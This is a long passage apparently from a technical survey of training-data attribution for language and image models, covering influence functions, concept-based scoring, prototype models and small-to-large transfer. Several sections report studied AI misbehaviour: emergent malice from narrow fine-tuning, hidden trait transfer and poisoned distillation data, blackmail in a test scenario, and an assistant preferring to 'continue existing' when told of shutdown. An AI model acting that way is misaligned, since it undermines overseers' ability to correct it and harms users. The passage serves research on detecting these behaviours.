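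Ruis and colleagues then searched the 500 highest-scoring documents for the answer to each question. For factual questions, they found it 55 percent of the time with the smaller model and 30 percent with the larger one, which was asked more obscure questions. For reasoning questions, the figures were 7.4 percent and zero, even though the sample contained relevant documents. In a partial search of it, they found documents containing individual steps for 13 of 20 arithmetic questions, but these documents had not scored highly.

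The high-scoring documents for reasoning questions often showed how to solve the same type of problem. Documents that calculate a slope, in code or mathematical notation, appeared in the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger. One was a JavaScript function for the equation of a line. Across all 5 million documents, scores were also correlated between questions that needed the same procedure with different numbers, but not between most pairs of factual questions.

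Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models apply procedures learned from many documents instead of retrieving answers. To check whether similar wording could explain the correlations, they wrote control questions that looked like the mathematics problems but required no reasoning, and mostly found no correlation. They report that the format of the written steps accounts for some of the correlations.

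The absence of answers from the top 500 is weaker evidence. A document that taught the model *3 × 7 = 21* early in training could still get a low score, because the finished model has almost no gradient on text it predicts well. The sample also covers only a small part of the pretraining data, so it could have missed rare documents with a large effect. Ruis and colleagues consider this unlikely for such simple arithmetic. They confirmed by retraining that their scores identify data that affects accuracy, but only in fine-tuning. Nobody has removed the slope documents from pretraining to see whether the models lose the ability.

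### Scoring examples against a concept

Partial matches are a particular problem for explaining a general trait, such as a tendency to give harmful advice, because any single response also contains incidental details. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) replaces the loss on the response with the strength of a concept inside the model. A vector v represents the concept, for example a direction in one layer that separates malicious responses from ordinary ones. The concept's strength for a query is v · a, where a is the model's internal state at that layer. The influence function then uses the gradient of v · a in place of the query's loss gradient and is otherwise unchanged.

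Kowal and colleagues give the example of a response about revenge that recommends buying a weapon and also mentions identity checks, privacy and free speech law. They grouped the training data by features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks internal states down into parts that people can often label. With an ordinary influence function, the top groups concerned legal terms, tax relief and restaurant experiences. When they used the concept vector, the top groups concerned slavery, conspiracy theories and crime, and most of these groups' influence came from the malicious half of the training data.

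To test the rankings, Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on four datasets. Half of each dataset was harmless, and the other half contained extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code or mathematical mistakes. Training on such narrow material can make a model behave badly on unrelated questions. The researchers removed the highest-scoring examples, retrained, and had another language model rate how malicious the new model's answers were. On all four datasets, the ratings fell more when the removed examples were chosen by Concept Influence than by ordinary influence scores.

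The advantage was less clear on OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations written by volunteers. Kowal and colleagues ranked the conversations by their estimated contribution to malicious behavior and trained only on the safest ones. Concept Influence did slightly worse than ordinary influence functions when they kept very little data, and better when they kept more than 10 percent. A much simpler method, which needs no gradients, did best overall. It ranks each conversation by v · a, the strength of the concept when the original model processes it. With the safest 5 percent of the data, the model followed instructions as well as one trained on everything, and its malice rating was 0.8 out of 100 instead of about 2.3.

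The simple method is also about 20 times faster than an influence function, but it measures whether a text displays the trait, not whether training on the text would instill it. Texts that display a trait often instill it too, as with the extreme opinions and the bad medical advice, where the method worked well. It sometimes failed completely on the mathematical mistakes. Wrong sums do not look malicious, but training on enough of them can still make a model's other answers worse.

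## How many examples share responsibility for one prediction?

Attribution tools usually show the ten or so highest-scoring examples. Such a list is a fair explanation of a prediction if those examples account for most of the total score and removing them all from the training data would change the prediction. A list can correctly identify the ten most influential examples and still fail both conditions.

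### Ten large scores and a million small ones

Suppose a token's logit is 10, and a million training examples contribute to it. The ten largest contributions are 0.05 each, and the rest average 0.0000095. Each of the top ten contributes over 5,000 times as much as the average remaining example, but together they make up only 5 percent of the logit, or 0.5.

Real contributions can also be negative, so the share depends on which total is used. If the positive contributions add up to 200 and the negative ones to −190, the logit is 10, and the same ten examples supply 5 percent of it but only 0.25 percent of the positive contributions. If they contributed 2 each, they would supply twice the logit but only a tenth of the positive contributions.

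Near-duplicates cause a different problem. Suppose A and B are the only tokens, and the only evidence about a context is a number of identical examples in which A comes next. If each example counts as much relative to the penalty as in the earlier four-example model, training gives these results:

| Copies in the training data | Probability of A |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.664 |
| 9 | 0.887 |
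| 10 | 0.895 |

Removing one of ten copies lowers the probability by less than 0.01. Ten such effects add up to 0.075, but removing all ten copies lowers it by 0.395. Output-layer contributions avoid this underestimate because they divide A's logit equally among the copies. But with thousands of copies, each share would be tiny, and a top-ten list might include none of them.

*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) tested redundancy by fine-tuning models on invented facts and changing one property of the dataset at a time. Redundant documents consistently made attribution worse.

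### How concentrated is influence in a large model?

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* used EK-FAC scores for 512-token sequences to measure how concentrated influence is. In a 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1 percent of sequences accounted for between 12 and 52 percent of the positive influence, depending on the query. That is highly concentrated, but 1 percent of 5 million sequences is still 50,000, which is too many to read through.

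The researchers call this a very crude measure because it ignores negative influence. If many sequences have random positive and negative effects that mostly cancel, counting only the positive ones inflates the total, so the top sequences' real share could be larger than measured.

The sizes of the scores are a better guide to how many examples share responsibility. A score of 1 means that adding one more copy of the sequence to the training data would raise the log-probability of the whole completion by 1. In the 52-billion-parameter model, scores above 0.1 were rare, and none of the eight queries plotted had a sequence scoring above 1. If effects simply added up, it would take 200 sequences with a score of 0.1 to account for a rise of 20 in a completion's log-probability. The researchers conclude that the completions they studied came from the combined contributions of many examples.

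For most queries, the highest scores followed a power law, a distribution in which a few values are far larger than the rest. Searching more of the corpus would therefore probably find sequences that score higher than those already found. The researchers usually skipped top sequences whose influence came from only a few tokens, because these often looked irrelevant. They don't know whether such sequences reflect errors in the method or real influence.

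### Attribution decay in image generators

Adding up scores shows how a method divides credit, but not whether any one training example was necessary. Zheng Dai and David Gifford tested necessity in *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable* (*Nature Communications*), which MIT's *When AI art has no author* (2026) summarizes. They studied diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise, not language models.

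Dai and Gifford avoided retraining for every removal by building each generator from many smaller networks, each trained on a different slice of the data:

1. Generate an image with the full ensemble.
2. Choose a training image and switch off every network that saw it.
3. Generate the image again with the remaining networks.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each training image, and record the largest difference from the original output.

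Dai and Gifford call this largest difference the counterfactual radius. Across 24 ensembles trained on between 256 and just over 160,000 images, the radius shrank as the training set grew, following an inverse power law. They call this attribution decay. With enough data, they could often remove any single image, all of an artist's images or every photograph of a person without changing the output. Semafor's *Gen AI outputs are unattributable, study finds* (2026) shows an image from a model trained on the work of 744 artists, next to the versions the model would have produced without each artist's work in turn.

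The decay persisted when Dai and Gifford kept the removed fraction constant, so it did not occur merely because each removal was a smaller fraction of a larger dataset. It also appeared when they trained 1,282 separate models at small scale instead of switching off networks. The ensembles' images were about as good as those from conventional diffusion models by standard measures, although ensembles did poorly with little data.

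Removing any one of the ten copies above changes almost nothing, but together they determine the prediction. So I don't think it follows, as Dai argues, that an item didn't affect the output if removing it leaves the output unchanged. Removing everything by one artist deals with repetition within that artist's work, but not with other artists who paint in the same style. The experiment shows that for many of the outputs, no single image or artist was necessary, but they may still have contributed.

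Commercial image generators also train on far more than 160,000 images, so applying the result to them means extrapolating the power law. MIT calls the question open for language models, and nobody seems to have run the same test on one. The answer may depend heavily on the query, since an invented fact may have only one source even in the largest corpus.

### Removing the top quarter of a fine-tuning set

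The closest evidence for language models comes from fine-tuning. Rosser and Lee, in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, fine-tuned a partly trained version of OLMo 3 7B on about 25,000 examples. They scored every example for its effect on seven behaviors, such as using bold type or telling users that their feelings are valid. Then they removed the highest-scoring 10 or 25 percent and trained again.

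For most of the behaviors, removing the highest-scoring examples worked no better than removing examples at random, whether the scores came from EK-FAC, the model's internal states or another language model acting as a judge. Only about 0.2 percent of the examples contained *valid* together with a word such as *feelings* or *concern*, but removing the top 10 percent did not make the model validate feelings any less. Filtering clearly reduced only one behavior, refusing harmful requests.

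Poor scoring is probably not the whole explanation. In a control experiment, Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which make a model misbehave more generally, with 6,000 harmless ones. Removing the 6,000 examples that the judge scored highest reduced the rate of misaligned answers from 18.7 percent to zero. Using EK-FAC scores instead reduced the rate only to 12.2 percent, compared with 13.9 percent for random removal.

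Rosser and Lee suspect that the model learned most of the behaviors before fine-tuning, as parts of an assistant persona that almost any fine-tuning data can bring out. Training on coding problems alone produced all the behaviors except refusal, though some were weaker. If Rosser and Lee are right, the fine-tuning examples share responsibility for triggering the persona. The model would have learned the persona itself from earlier training text, which was not considered for removal.

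### Traits that no document displays

Some data can pass on a trait without displaying it. On Anthropic's alignment blog, researchers describe a "student" model that came to prefer owls after training on number sequences written by a "teacher" model that preferred owls. The preference transferred only when the two models shared a base model. Reading the highest-scoring sequences would not show why the student prefers owls, because no sequence mentions them.

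The problem also arises in ordinary distillation, where developers train one model on the responses of another, called the teacher. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, studied traits including confusion about the date and blackmail in a contrived test scenario. They found small sets of prompts for which using a different teacher's responses removed these two traits but dropping the prompts did not, so a removal test alone would have made the prompts look unimportant. One possible reason is that the remaining examples still teach the trait when some are dropped, whereas another teacher's responses counteract it.

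In *GhostBusters* (November 2026), Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda study the case where the signal is subtle and spread across the dataset. They note that distillation can transmit a trait even after developers filter out the documents that obviously display it. They use Phantom Transfer, a testbed with poisoned and clean sets of teacher responses, so they know which trait a method should find. They report that their unsupervised method, GradDiff, can identify that trait. Identifying what a dataset teaches as a whole is a different task from ranking its examples, and it may be possible even when no example stands out.

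### Scoring regions of a corpus

Even if no short list of documents explains an ability, a developer may be able to say what kind of text supports it. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Social Reasoning Come From?*, tried this with OLMo3-7B, a model whose training corpus is public:

1. Sort web pages and PDF text from the corpus into 24 topics and 24 formats, which gives 576 bins such as *Social Life* × *Q&A Forum*.
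2. Sample up to 10,000 documents from each bin, for a total of 5.7 million.
3. Use TrackStar to score every document against the questions in four multiple-choice benchmarks.
4. Average the scores in each bin, then standardize the 576 averages for each benchmark to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

Averaging 10,000 document scores makes the random error 100 times smaller than in a single score, if the errors are independent. It does not remove errors that affect a whole bin in the same way. *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (2026) found a possible source of such errors. Benchmark gradients were similar when the answers had a similar format, whatever the task, and nearly unrelated when the same task used a different kind of format. A benchmark's profile could therefore partly reflect the answer format its questions require.

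SocialIQA, a test of reasoning about social situations, had a different profile from the other three benchmarks, which cover science reasoning, science and mathematics knowledge, and social-science knowledge. Its profile had a correlation of at most 0.22 with each of theirs, while their correlations with one another were much higher (Matlin and colleagues give the range as 0.53 to 0.86 in one place and 0.76 to 0.86 in another). Training data about literature and social life helped on SocialIQA but hurt on the other three, which benefited most from documentation.

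One odd bin, *Literature* × *Customer Support*, accounts for about 44 percent of the variation in SocialIQA's profile, although Matlin and colleagues describe the benchmark's support as broad and evenly distributed and say that no single bin drives the contrast. The bin's standardized score is 16.0, which contributes 256 to a sum of squares of about 576 across the 576 bins. The same bin scored −7.3 and −5.8 on the two knowledge benchmarks. If the correlations are Pearson correlations, this bin lowers SocialIQA's correlations with those benchmarks by about 0.20 and 0.16.

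The averages also do not show how much each bin contributed to an ability, because a bin with a high average but few documents in the full corpus may matter less than a large bin with a modest average. The bins leave out about 13 percent of the corpus, including code, mathematics, arXiv papers and Wikipedia, which could matter a lot for the science benchmarks.

Matlin and colleagues checked the scores using unlearning, which is further training that makes a finished model worse at chosen documents but is meant to preserve its other abilities. For each topic, they compared unlearning the documents that scored highest for a benchmark to unlearning random documents from the same topic.

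| Benchmark | Did forgetting high scorers do more damage than forgetting random documents? |
|---|---|
| SocialIQA | Yes, clearly |
| MMLU STEM (science and mathematics knowledge) | Weak evidence: significant on one statistical test but not on another |
| MMLU Social Sciences | No significant difference |
| ARC-Challenge (science reasoning) | No, typically slightly less damage |

This comparison can't show whether high-scoring topics matter more than low-scoring ones, because both sets of documents come from the same topic. It only tests whether scores pick out the important documents within a topic. Matlin and colleagues use bins because they consider document scores too noisy, yet their check depends on document scores. Unlearning random documents from high-scoring and low-scoring bins would test the map itself. Even then, unlearning alters a finished model, and the result may differ from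 a model that never saw the text.

### Building a model whose predictions come apart

Instead of dividing up credit afterward, a developer can build a model that makes each prediction from a few identifiable parts. Ley, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype Language Models*, do this with a design called PRISM. It learns a set of prototypes, vectors of the same length as the final hidden state, and predicts a token as follows:

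1. Compute the final hidden state h with an ordinary network.
2. Find the prototypes most similar to h. The largest model uses up to 32 of its 16,384 prototypes at a time.
3. Multiply each selected prototype p_i by its similarity a_i and add up the results. Whatever part of h this sum misses is the residual r.
4. Multiply the prototypes and the residual by the output vectors:

logit of v = θ_v · r + Σ a_i (θ_v · p_i)

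During training, extra terms in the loss pull the prototypes toward real hidden states, so each one represents a neighborhood of similar training contexts. In one example, a sentence from a children's story ended *it can be fixed with a little*. A prototype for common phrases supported *bit*, one for practical actions supported *help*, and another supported *love* and *care*.

The list is short because each entry represents a group of examples. The split into prototypes and a residual is exact for any set of prototypes, because the residual contains whatever they miss. The split is therefore more useful the less the residual matters. In a small model trained on children's stories, removing the residual raised the loss by 0.64, from 1.25 to 1.89, while removing the prototypes raised it by about 8.

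PRISM also speeds up influence scores. When only the prototypes can change, each training example needs a short stored record instead of a full gradient. On a 124-million-parameter model, this method computed scores 470 times faster than EK-FAC. Nearly all of the gain came from storing the records beforehand, since the method was only twice as fast as EK-FAC without them.

The extra parameters and computation are small. The largest model has 1.7 percent more parameters than an ordinary one and trains at 97 percent of that model's speed. The loss in quality is usually more noticeable than these increases. Lower perplexity is better, and accuracy is the average over seven benchmarks.

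| Parameters and corpus | Training tokens, ordinary / PRISM | Perplexity, ordinary / PRISM | Accuracy, ordinary / PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million, FineWeb-Edu | 10 billion / 10 billion | 21.45 / 23.56 | 44.2% / 42.9% |
| 760 million, FineWeb-Edu | 10 billion / 10 billion | 16.18 / 18.38 | 47.4% / 45.2% |
| 1.6 billion, FineWeb-Edu | 10 billion / 10 billion | 15.24 / 15.96 | 48.9% / 49.0% |
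| 1.6 billion, Nemotron-CC | 10 billion / 10 billion | 15.50 / 17.90 | 49.7% / 47.3% |
| 1.6 billion, Nemotron-CC | 10 billion / 50 billion | 15.50 / 15.26 | 49.7% / 49.8% |

On Nemotron-CC, PRISM needed five times as much training text to catch up with the ordinary model. The small gap for the largest FineWeb-Edu model may not be due only to the model's size, because that run also used more prototypes and activated fewer of them at a time.

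Developers also can't simply add PRISM to an existing model. When Ley and colleagues fitted prototypes to an already trained network, the predictions stayed about as good, but the prototypes were much further from real training contexts than when they trained the network and prototypes together.

Like output-layer contributions, PRISM leaves out how examples shaped the hidden states, because it decomposes only the output layer. Ley and colleagues suggest putting prototypes in the lower layers too, which would extend the decomposition to the computation that produces them. They have not yet tested the scores by retraining without the high-scoring examples.

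## Do the same examples matter in small and large models?

Researchers run many retraining experiments on small models because retraining a large one hundreds of times would take too much computation. They have compared small and large models in four ways, and agreement in one of them does not guarantee agreement in the others:

- Do both models have the same share of high-scoring examples?
- Do the same individual examples score high in both?
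- Does a change in the training data move both models' losses in the same way?
- Does the same kind of text influence both?

### Putting scores on one scale

Raw scores from models of different sizes are not on the same scale. In the GPT-2 family, the final hidden state has 768 entries in the smallest model and 1,600 in the largest. If a typical entry has a size of about 1 in both, the dot product of a hidden state with itself is about 768 in the smallest model and 1,600 in the largest. An example with the same coefficient and direction would then contribute about twice as much in the larger model, before rescaling. Gradient dot products are summed over all parameters, so they depend on the number of parameters. TracIn also multiplies them by the learning rate, which developers usually set lower for larger models. Influence functions have a common unit, the change in the query's loss, but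 Ilyas and Engstrom found that EK-FAC's estimates of that change can be badly wrong in size.

Rank correlation avoids the problem by replacing each score with its position in the list. If three examples score 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01 in one model and 9, 4 and 1 in another, the rank correlation is 1. With a large corpus, however, rank correlation mostly reflects the order of examples that hardly matter. Top-k overlap covers only the top of the list. It is the share of the k highest-scoring examples in one model that are also among the k highest in the other. This share has to be compared with chance, since two random selections of 2.5 percent of the data have about 2.5 percent of their members in common.

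Neither measure removes noise. Suppose the true effects are identical in two models, and each model's scores have a correlation of 0.4 with them. If the errors are independent, the two lists of scores have a correlation of only 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. A low correlation between sizes is therefore hard to interpret without the correlation between two training runs at the same size. Both models' scores should also come from the same attribution method, because different methods agree little at any size, as Schoenegger and Roth found.

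### The share of support samples at four sizes

Li and colleagues trained three larger models on WikiText-2 and counted their support samples, the examples whose true next token gets a probability of at most 0.1.

| Parameters | Evaluation loss | Support samples (millions) | Share of training examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 117 million | 5.05 | 1.29 | 54% |
| 345 million | 5.01 | 1.28 | 54% |
| 774 million | 5.02 | 1.13 | 47% |
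| 1.5 billion | 5.13 | 1.26 | 53% |

They describe their findings as consistent across sizes. But all four models learned from the same 2.37 million examples, and the largest has more than 600 parameters per example. The extra parameters did not help on new text, since the evaluation losses are nearly the same and the largest model's is the highest. The table therefore compares four models that the small corpus limited to about the same performance.

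The dip at 774 million parameters may have little to do with size. Support samples depend on the loss on training text, but Li and colleagues choose the checkpoint by its loss on validation text. Two checkpoints can have the same validation loss even if one has memorized more of the training text, and that one would have fewer support samples.

Larger models normally train on more text. In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) increased model size and training text together, from 125 million parameters and 2.7 billion tokens to 760 million parameters and 15.3 billion tokens. The final loss was 3.85 for the smallest model, 3.05 for one with 350 million parameters and 2.77 for the largest. With losses that far apart, the share of examples with a loss above 2.3 would almost certainly fall as the models grow.

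Equal shares also don't show that the models have the same support samples. The 117-million and 345-million models of Li and colleagues could have anywhere from 0.20 million to 1.28 million in common. The real number is probably near the upper end, because a token's frequency and the few tokens before it explain much of its loss in any model. The shares by part of speech also suggest a large overlap. At 774 million parameters, 82 percent of verbs and 16 percent of punctuation marks were support samples, compared with 86 and 20 percent in the smallest model. Still, these percentages could be similar even if the individual tokens were different. Running each model over the corpus once and comparing the losses example by example would show how many support samples they share, but Li and colleagues do not report this comparison.

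They repeated their removal experiments with a 774-million-parameter model. The table shows how much the test loss rose compared with the model trained on all the data.

| What they retrained | Training data | Rise at 117 million parameters | Rise at 774 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output vectors | Support samples only | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Output vectors | Weighted sample | 0.05 | 0.05 |
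| Output vectors | Random sample | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Whole model | Support samples only | 1.49 | 1.65 |
| Whole model | Weighted sample | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| Whole model | Random sample | 0.39 | 0.49 |

The order is the same at both sizes, including the reversal between weighted and random sampling when the whole model is retrained. The rises are larger at 774 million parameters, but this is not clear evidence that bigger models need the low scorers more, because the set of support samples and the random sample were also smaller for that model, with 1.13 million examples instead of 1.29 million.

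The replication makes it unlikely that the reversal was an accident of one training run. But it doesn't help explain the reversal, because the rival explanation, based on skewed next-token proportions, predicts the same order at any size.

### Changing the data for both models

Khaddaj and colleagues asked whether a small model's response to a change of training data predicts a large model's response:

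1. Choose ten training sets. Some come from a single source, such as Wikipedia, books or scientific articles, and four come from methods that select web text for or against a particular test.
2. Train a small model and a 760-million-parameter model on each set. The small models range from about 40 million parameters upward, and each gets an amount of text suited to its size.
3. Measure every model's loss on six kinds of test text.
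4. For each kind of test text, plot the ten losses of the large models against the ten losses of the small ones, and compute R², the share of the variation that a straight line explains.

| Test text | R² with 57 million parameters | R² with 37 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| C4 (web pages) | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a short scene continues) | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| LAMBADA (the last word of a passage) | 0.97 | 0.96 |
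| TriviaQA (trivia questions) | 0.97 | – |
| The Pile (mixed sources) | 0.89 | 0.74 |
| SQuAD (questions about a given passage) | 0.65 | 0.46 |

The 57-million-parameter model used 175 times less computation than the large one, and the 37-million-parameter model 370 times less. For the first comparison, an appendix instead gives 80 million parameters and 85 times less computation. The small models predicted the large ones very well on most tests. The smallest did poorly on SQuAD, and its correlation was also low on TriviaQA, which the table leaves out.

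A small model can help predict a large model's loss on a task even when the small model cannot do that task. On HellaSwag and on COPA, a test of cause and effect, some small models were no more accurate than random guessing, yet their losses still tracked those of the large model. Accuracy changes only when a model switches between a right and a wrong answer, while loss also reflects smaller shifts in probability. Better data can therefore lower a small model's loss before any of its answers change.

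However, these changes to the data are enormous. Replacing Wikipedia with scientific articles can change the loss on web pages by a large fraction of a nat, and the loss would move in the same direction in almost any two models. An R² of 0.99 over ten such changes does not show that removing one document, or even 1 percent of a corpus, would affect the models similarly. With only ten points, one or two unusual corpora can also largely determine the result. And because the larger models trained on more text, the experiment can't separate the effect of size from the effect of more training.

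Averages over a whole test can also hide disagreement about single predictions. Khaddaj and colleagues computed R² separately for each test item and found that it was high for the great majority of HellaSwag items but varied widely on SQuAD. Anyone explaining a model's answer to a particular question therefore needs to check the agreement on that item.

They tested smaller changes on CIFAR-10, using versions of the same image network with 0.7 million and 45 million parameters. For each of four test pictures, they made many reduced training sets. Most of these lacked up to 10 percent of the training pictures, chosen at random from the whole set or from those with extreme scores or similarities. They trained eight networks of each size on every set and averaged the results to reduce random variation between runs. The averaged results for the small and large networks were almost perfectly correlated,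 with an R² between 0.97 and 0.99. Some of the sets lacked 25 to 75 percent of the pictures in the test picture's own class, and these large removals probably account for part of the close fit. Nobody seems to have done the equivalent experiment with language models.

### Do the same examples rank high?

For language models, the most direct comparison of individual examples in the same work gives a much less encouraging answer. Khaddaj and colleagues used TRAK to score 80 million stretches of training text by their effect on LAMBADA and SQuAD, with models of three sizes. These are the rank correlations between the lists of scores:

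| Sizes compared (parameters) | LAMBADA | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|
| 125 million and 350 million | 0.22 | 0.09 |
| 350 million and 760 million | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 125 million and 760 million | 0.16 | 0.05 |

These numbers are hard to interpret without a comparison between two sets of models of the same size. Khaddaj and colleagues averaged the scores over only three models per size, each trained on a different random part of the data. If the scores from two sets of 760-million-parameter models also had a correlation of about 0.2, model size would explain little of the disagreement.

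The image results suggest that noise or other peculiarities of small models are a large part of the problem. Khaddaj and colleagues compared networks of eight widths on CIFAR-10, each double the one before, and averaged over eight networks per width. The rank correlation between scores was 0.26 for the two narrowest widths and 0.70 for the two widest. Both pairs differ in width by a factor of two, so the difference in width alone cannot explain why the narrow networks agree so much less. The correlation between the narrowest and widest networks was 0.14.

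Lists of top examples can look more alike than these correlations suggest. Khaddaj and colleagues show the most helpful and most harmful training pictures for a picture of a goldfish at three network sizes. The most helpful were goldfish at all three sizes, while the most harmful were clownfish for the smallest and largest networks and sea slugs for the middle one. But nearly any sensible method would rank goldfish pictures as helpful for a goldfish, so such lists are weak evidence that the scores agree.

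With fine-tuning data, the top-ranked examples overlap more between small and large models. Luo and colleagues ranked fine-tuning examples by their influence on whether a model declines to answer unanswerable questions. OLMo2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters shared 41.5 percent of their top examples and 49.5 percent of their bottom ones. The overlap expected by chance is about 2.5 percent for selections of the size that Luo and colleagues normally use.

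Some of that overlap may come from errors shared by both sets of scores. Luo and colleagues used EK-FAC for both models, and deleting or repeating the selected examples did not reliably have the predicted effect. If the method gives high scores to a certain style of response regardless of its real effect, the same examples will rank high at both sizes. Both models also come from one family. Across the study's four models, which come from three families, rewriting the supposedly harmful examples did not always have the same effect over the course of training. Luo and colleagues suggest that differences in pretraining data may be the reason.

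### Scoring with a small model

Developers often compute scores on a small model and use them for a large one. Khaddaj and colleagues estimate that training a 125-million-parameter model and scoring 80 million sequences with it takes about a sixth of the computation needed with a 760-million-parameter model, and 1/82 of that needed with an 8-billion-parameter model. At the smaller sizes, most of the computation goes to scoring, because the model trains on only part of the data but scores all of it. At 760 million parameters, training accounts for less than 3 percent of the total.

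In image classification, the small models' importance scores predicted the large model's behavior almost as well as its own scores did. On ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million labeled photographs, the linear datamodeling score fell from 0.21 to 0.19 with networks up to 1,000 times smaller. On CIFAR-10, the score dropped sharply only with networks even smaller than that. But 0.21 is a low score, and a small network can easily match a large one when the method predicts poorly with both. Khaddaj and colleagues warn that the result could change with more accurate methods.

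For language models, they tested the scores by using them to choose training data. They selected the best sequences from the pool of 80 million according to models of different sizes, then trained a 760-million-parameter model on each selection. Training on any of these selections gave much better results on LAMBADA and SQuAD than training on the same amount of random text. The improvement began to shrink only when the scoring model used about a quarter of the large model's training computation.

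The scores are useful for SQuAD even though the lists from models of different sizes have a correlation below 0.1, probably because so many sequences are selected. The 760-million-parameter model trains on about 7.5 million sequences, so errors in individual scores largely average out. To be useful here, a list only has to contain more helpful text than a random selection, so two lists can both succeed while having few sequences in common.

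Errors in the scores can cancel out over a large set of examples, but they have little room to do so among the ten highest scorers for one prediction. A small model is therefore a reasonable tool for choosing text in bulk, but the evidence doesn't support using its top ten to explain a large model's answer. The small model may not even make the same prediction. We can still use it to compute scores for the large model's answer, but they would describe how the small model could come to give an answer to which it assigns low probability.

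### From shared words to shared themes

Even if the individual examples differ, the kind of text that matters could be the same across model sizes. The samples that Khaddaj and colleagues print for SQuAD, a dataset of questions and answers, are slight evidence of this. One of the texts that helped the 125-million-parameter model was a transcript of audience questions with answers. One that helped the 350-million-parameter model was a quiz, and one that helped the 760-million-parameter model was a page of questions to a city council. The other samples fit this pattern less well, and include garbled advertising for prescription drugs.

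*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* found that the most influential training text was clearly different in kind for models with 810 million and 52 billion parameters. In one query, a person tells an AI assistant that it is about to be shut down, and the assistant replies that it would prefer to *continue existing and learning*. For the smaller model, the 20 most influential training sequences all shared short strings of tokens with the query but had little or no connection to it in meaning. One was about Anglican bishops after the American Revolution, and another was about an Israeli coalition government that had *no right to continue existing*.

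The top sequences for the 52-billion-parameter model shared few words with the query but had related themes. The highest-ranked was a scene from a novel in which a spaceship's crew must leave behind its computer, Hal, which asks them why. In the next, a man dying of thirst in a desert meets a snake. The researchers saw the same shift from shared words to shared ideas in queries about programming, mathematics and role-play. They also say that influence between languages, where training text in one language affects a completion in another, becomes more abstract in larger models.

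The abstraction was limited, because a training sequence had a significant influence only if phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the completion. Reversing the order reduced the influence to almost nothing.

The comparison uses the same query for both models, but the small model probably predicts the assistant's reply much less accurately, down to its individual words. Its gradient would then mostly reflect which words tend to follow which, so training text with the same phrases would rank high. If so, the small model's list reflects how much it still has to learn about ordinary word sequences, and the same model might give more thematic lists for text that it predicts well. Grouping queries by each model's loss would help test this.

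The evidence for both models is further limited because the researchers searched only part of the pretraining data and scored only the feed-forward layers. They also computed influence using the pretrained models, although a fine-tuned assistant had written the reply about being shut down.

Later work supports parts of this picture but does not repeat the experiment. Ruis and colleagues found that documents showing a procedure mattered for mathematics problems in both of their models, which had 7 and 35 billion parameters. The TrackStar paper reports that the gap between the passages that influence a model and the passages that state the fact narrows as models grow, according to a summary in *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues, 2026). This agrees with the 2023 finding that larger models depend less on superficial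 matches, though the link between a fact and a passage that states it is less abstract than the one between a lonely computer and a dying man. Sindlinger and colleagues varied the amount of training text from 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens, but they used only small models with one architecture and left larger scales as an open question.

The 52-billion-parameter model from 2023 appears to be the largest in any published comparison of this kind, but the researchers described it as far smaller than the leading models of the time.

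### Six sizes over the course of pretraining

Nishida and colleagues also compared models of different sizes, but with a different kind of importance score. They studied six sizes of Pythia, a family of public models all trained on the same collection of text, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Pythia's developers saved 154 checkpoints of each model, so researchers can track the scores throughout training.

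The score has no query. It measures how far an example moves the model toward the parameters it will have when training ends:

score = 2 × u_k · (θ_final − θ) − u_k · u

Here θ is the current parameters, u_k is the update caused by example k, and u is the update from the whole batch. Suppose a model's only parameter is now 0 and will end at 1, and two examples each raise it by 0.1. The squared distance to its final value falls from 1 to 0.64. Each example scores 2 × 0.1 × 1 − 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.18, and the two scores add up to the total drop of 0.36. An example that lowered the parameter would get a negative score.

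In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, the average score peaked about 40,000 steps into a run of 143,000. Only 0 to 1 percent of examples had negative scores up to about step 70,000, but 8 to 10 percent did near the end. Surprising text mattered most in the middle of training. With scores rescaled to be positive, the fifth of examples with the highest perplexity rose from 20 to 25 percent of the total score, while the fifth with the lowest fell from 20 to 15 percent. Texts about science and computers were common among the lowest scorers in the first half of training and rarer later, while literature became more common among them.

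The models with 410 million parameters or more broadly followed this pattern, although the changes were weaker in the largest. The two smallest differed in several ways:

- In the 70-million and 160-million models, surprising text gained importance only toward the end of training.
- In both, texts about science and computers became more common among the lowest scorers late in training, when they were becoming rarer in the larger models.
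- In the 160-million model, the average score was high early and late, with a dip in the middle.

Nishida and colleagues suggest that small models go through the same phases more slowly, so training ends before they reach the later ones. Additional runs make it unlikely that the difference is due to chance. In all three 160-million-parameter models, which had different starting parameters and data orders, science and computing became more common among the low-scoring examples late in training. Two of three 410-million-parameter models showed the opposite trend, and training had failed in the third.

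The larger models agree on the subjects of the lowest-scoring 5 percent of examples, but no single trend in the highest-scoring 5 percent appeared at all six sizes. Scores were smaller in larger models, which Nishida and colleagues attribute partly to different learning rates. They compared groups of texts, not individual sequences, so science could rank high in two models at the same stage because of entirely different articles.

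The method is also approximate. It treats training as plain gradient descent, although the models used an adaptive optimizer, and it estimates what happened between saved checkpoints. To check the second approximation, Nishida and colleagues repeated parts of the 70-million-parameter model's training and saved every step. The rank correlation between the approximate scores and those computed from every step was 0.59 early in training, 0.81 in the middle and 0.95 late. They did not repeat this check for larger models.

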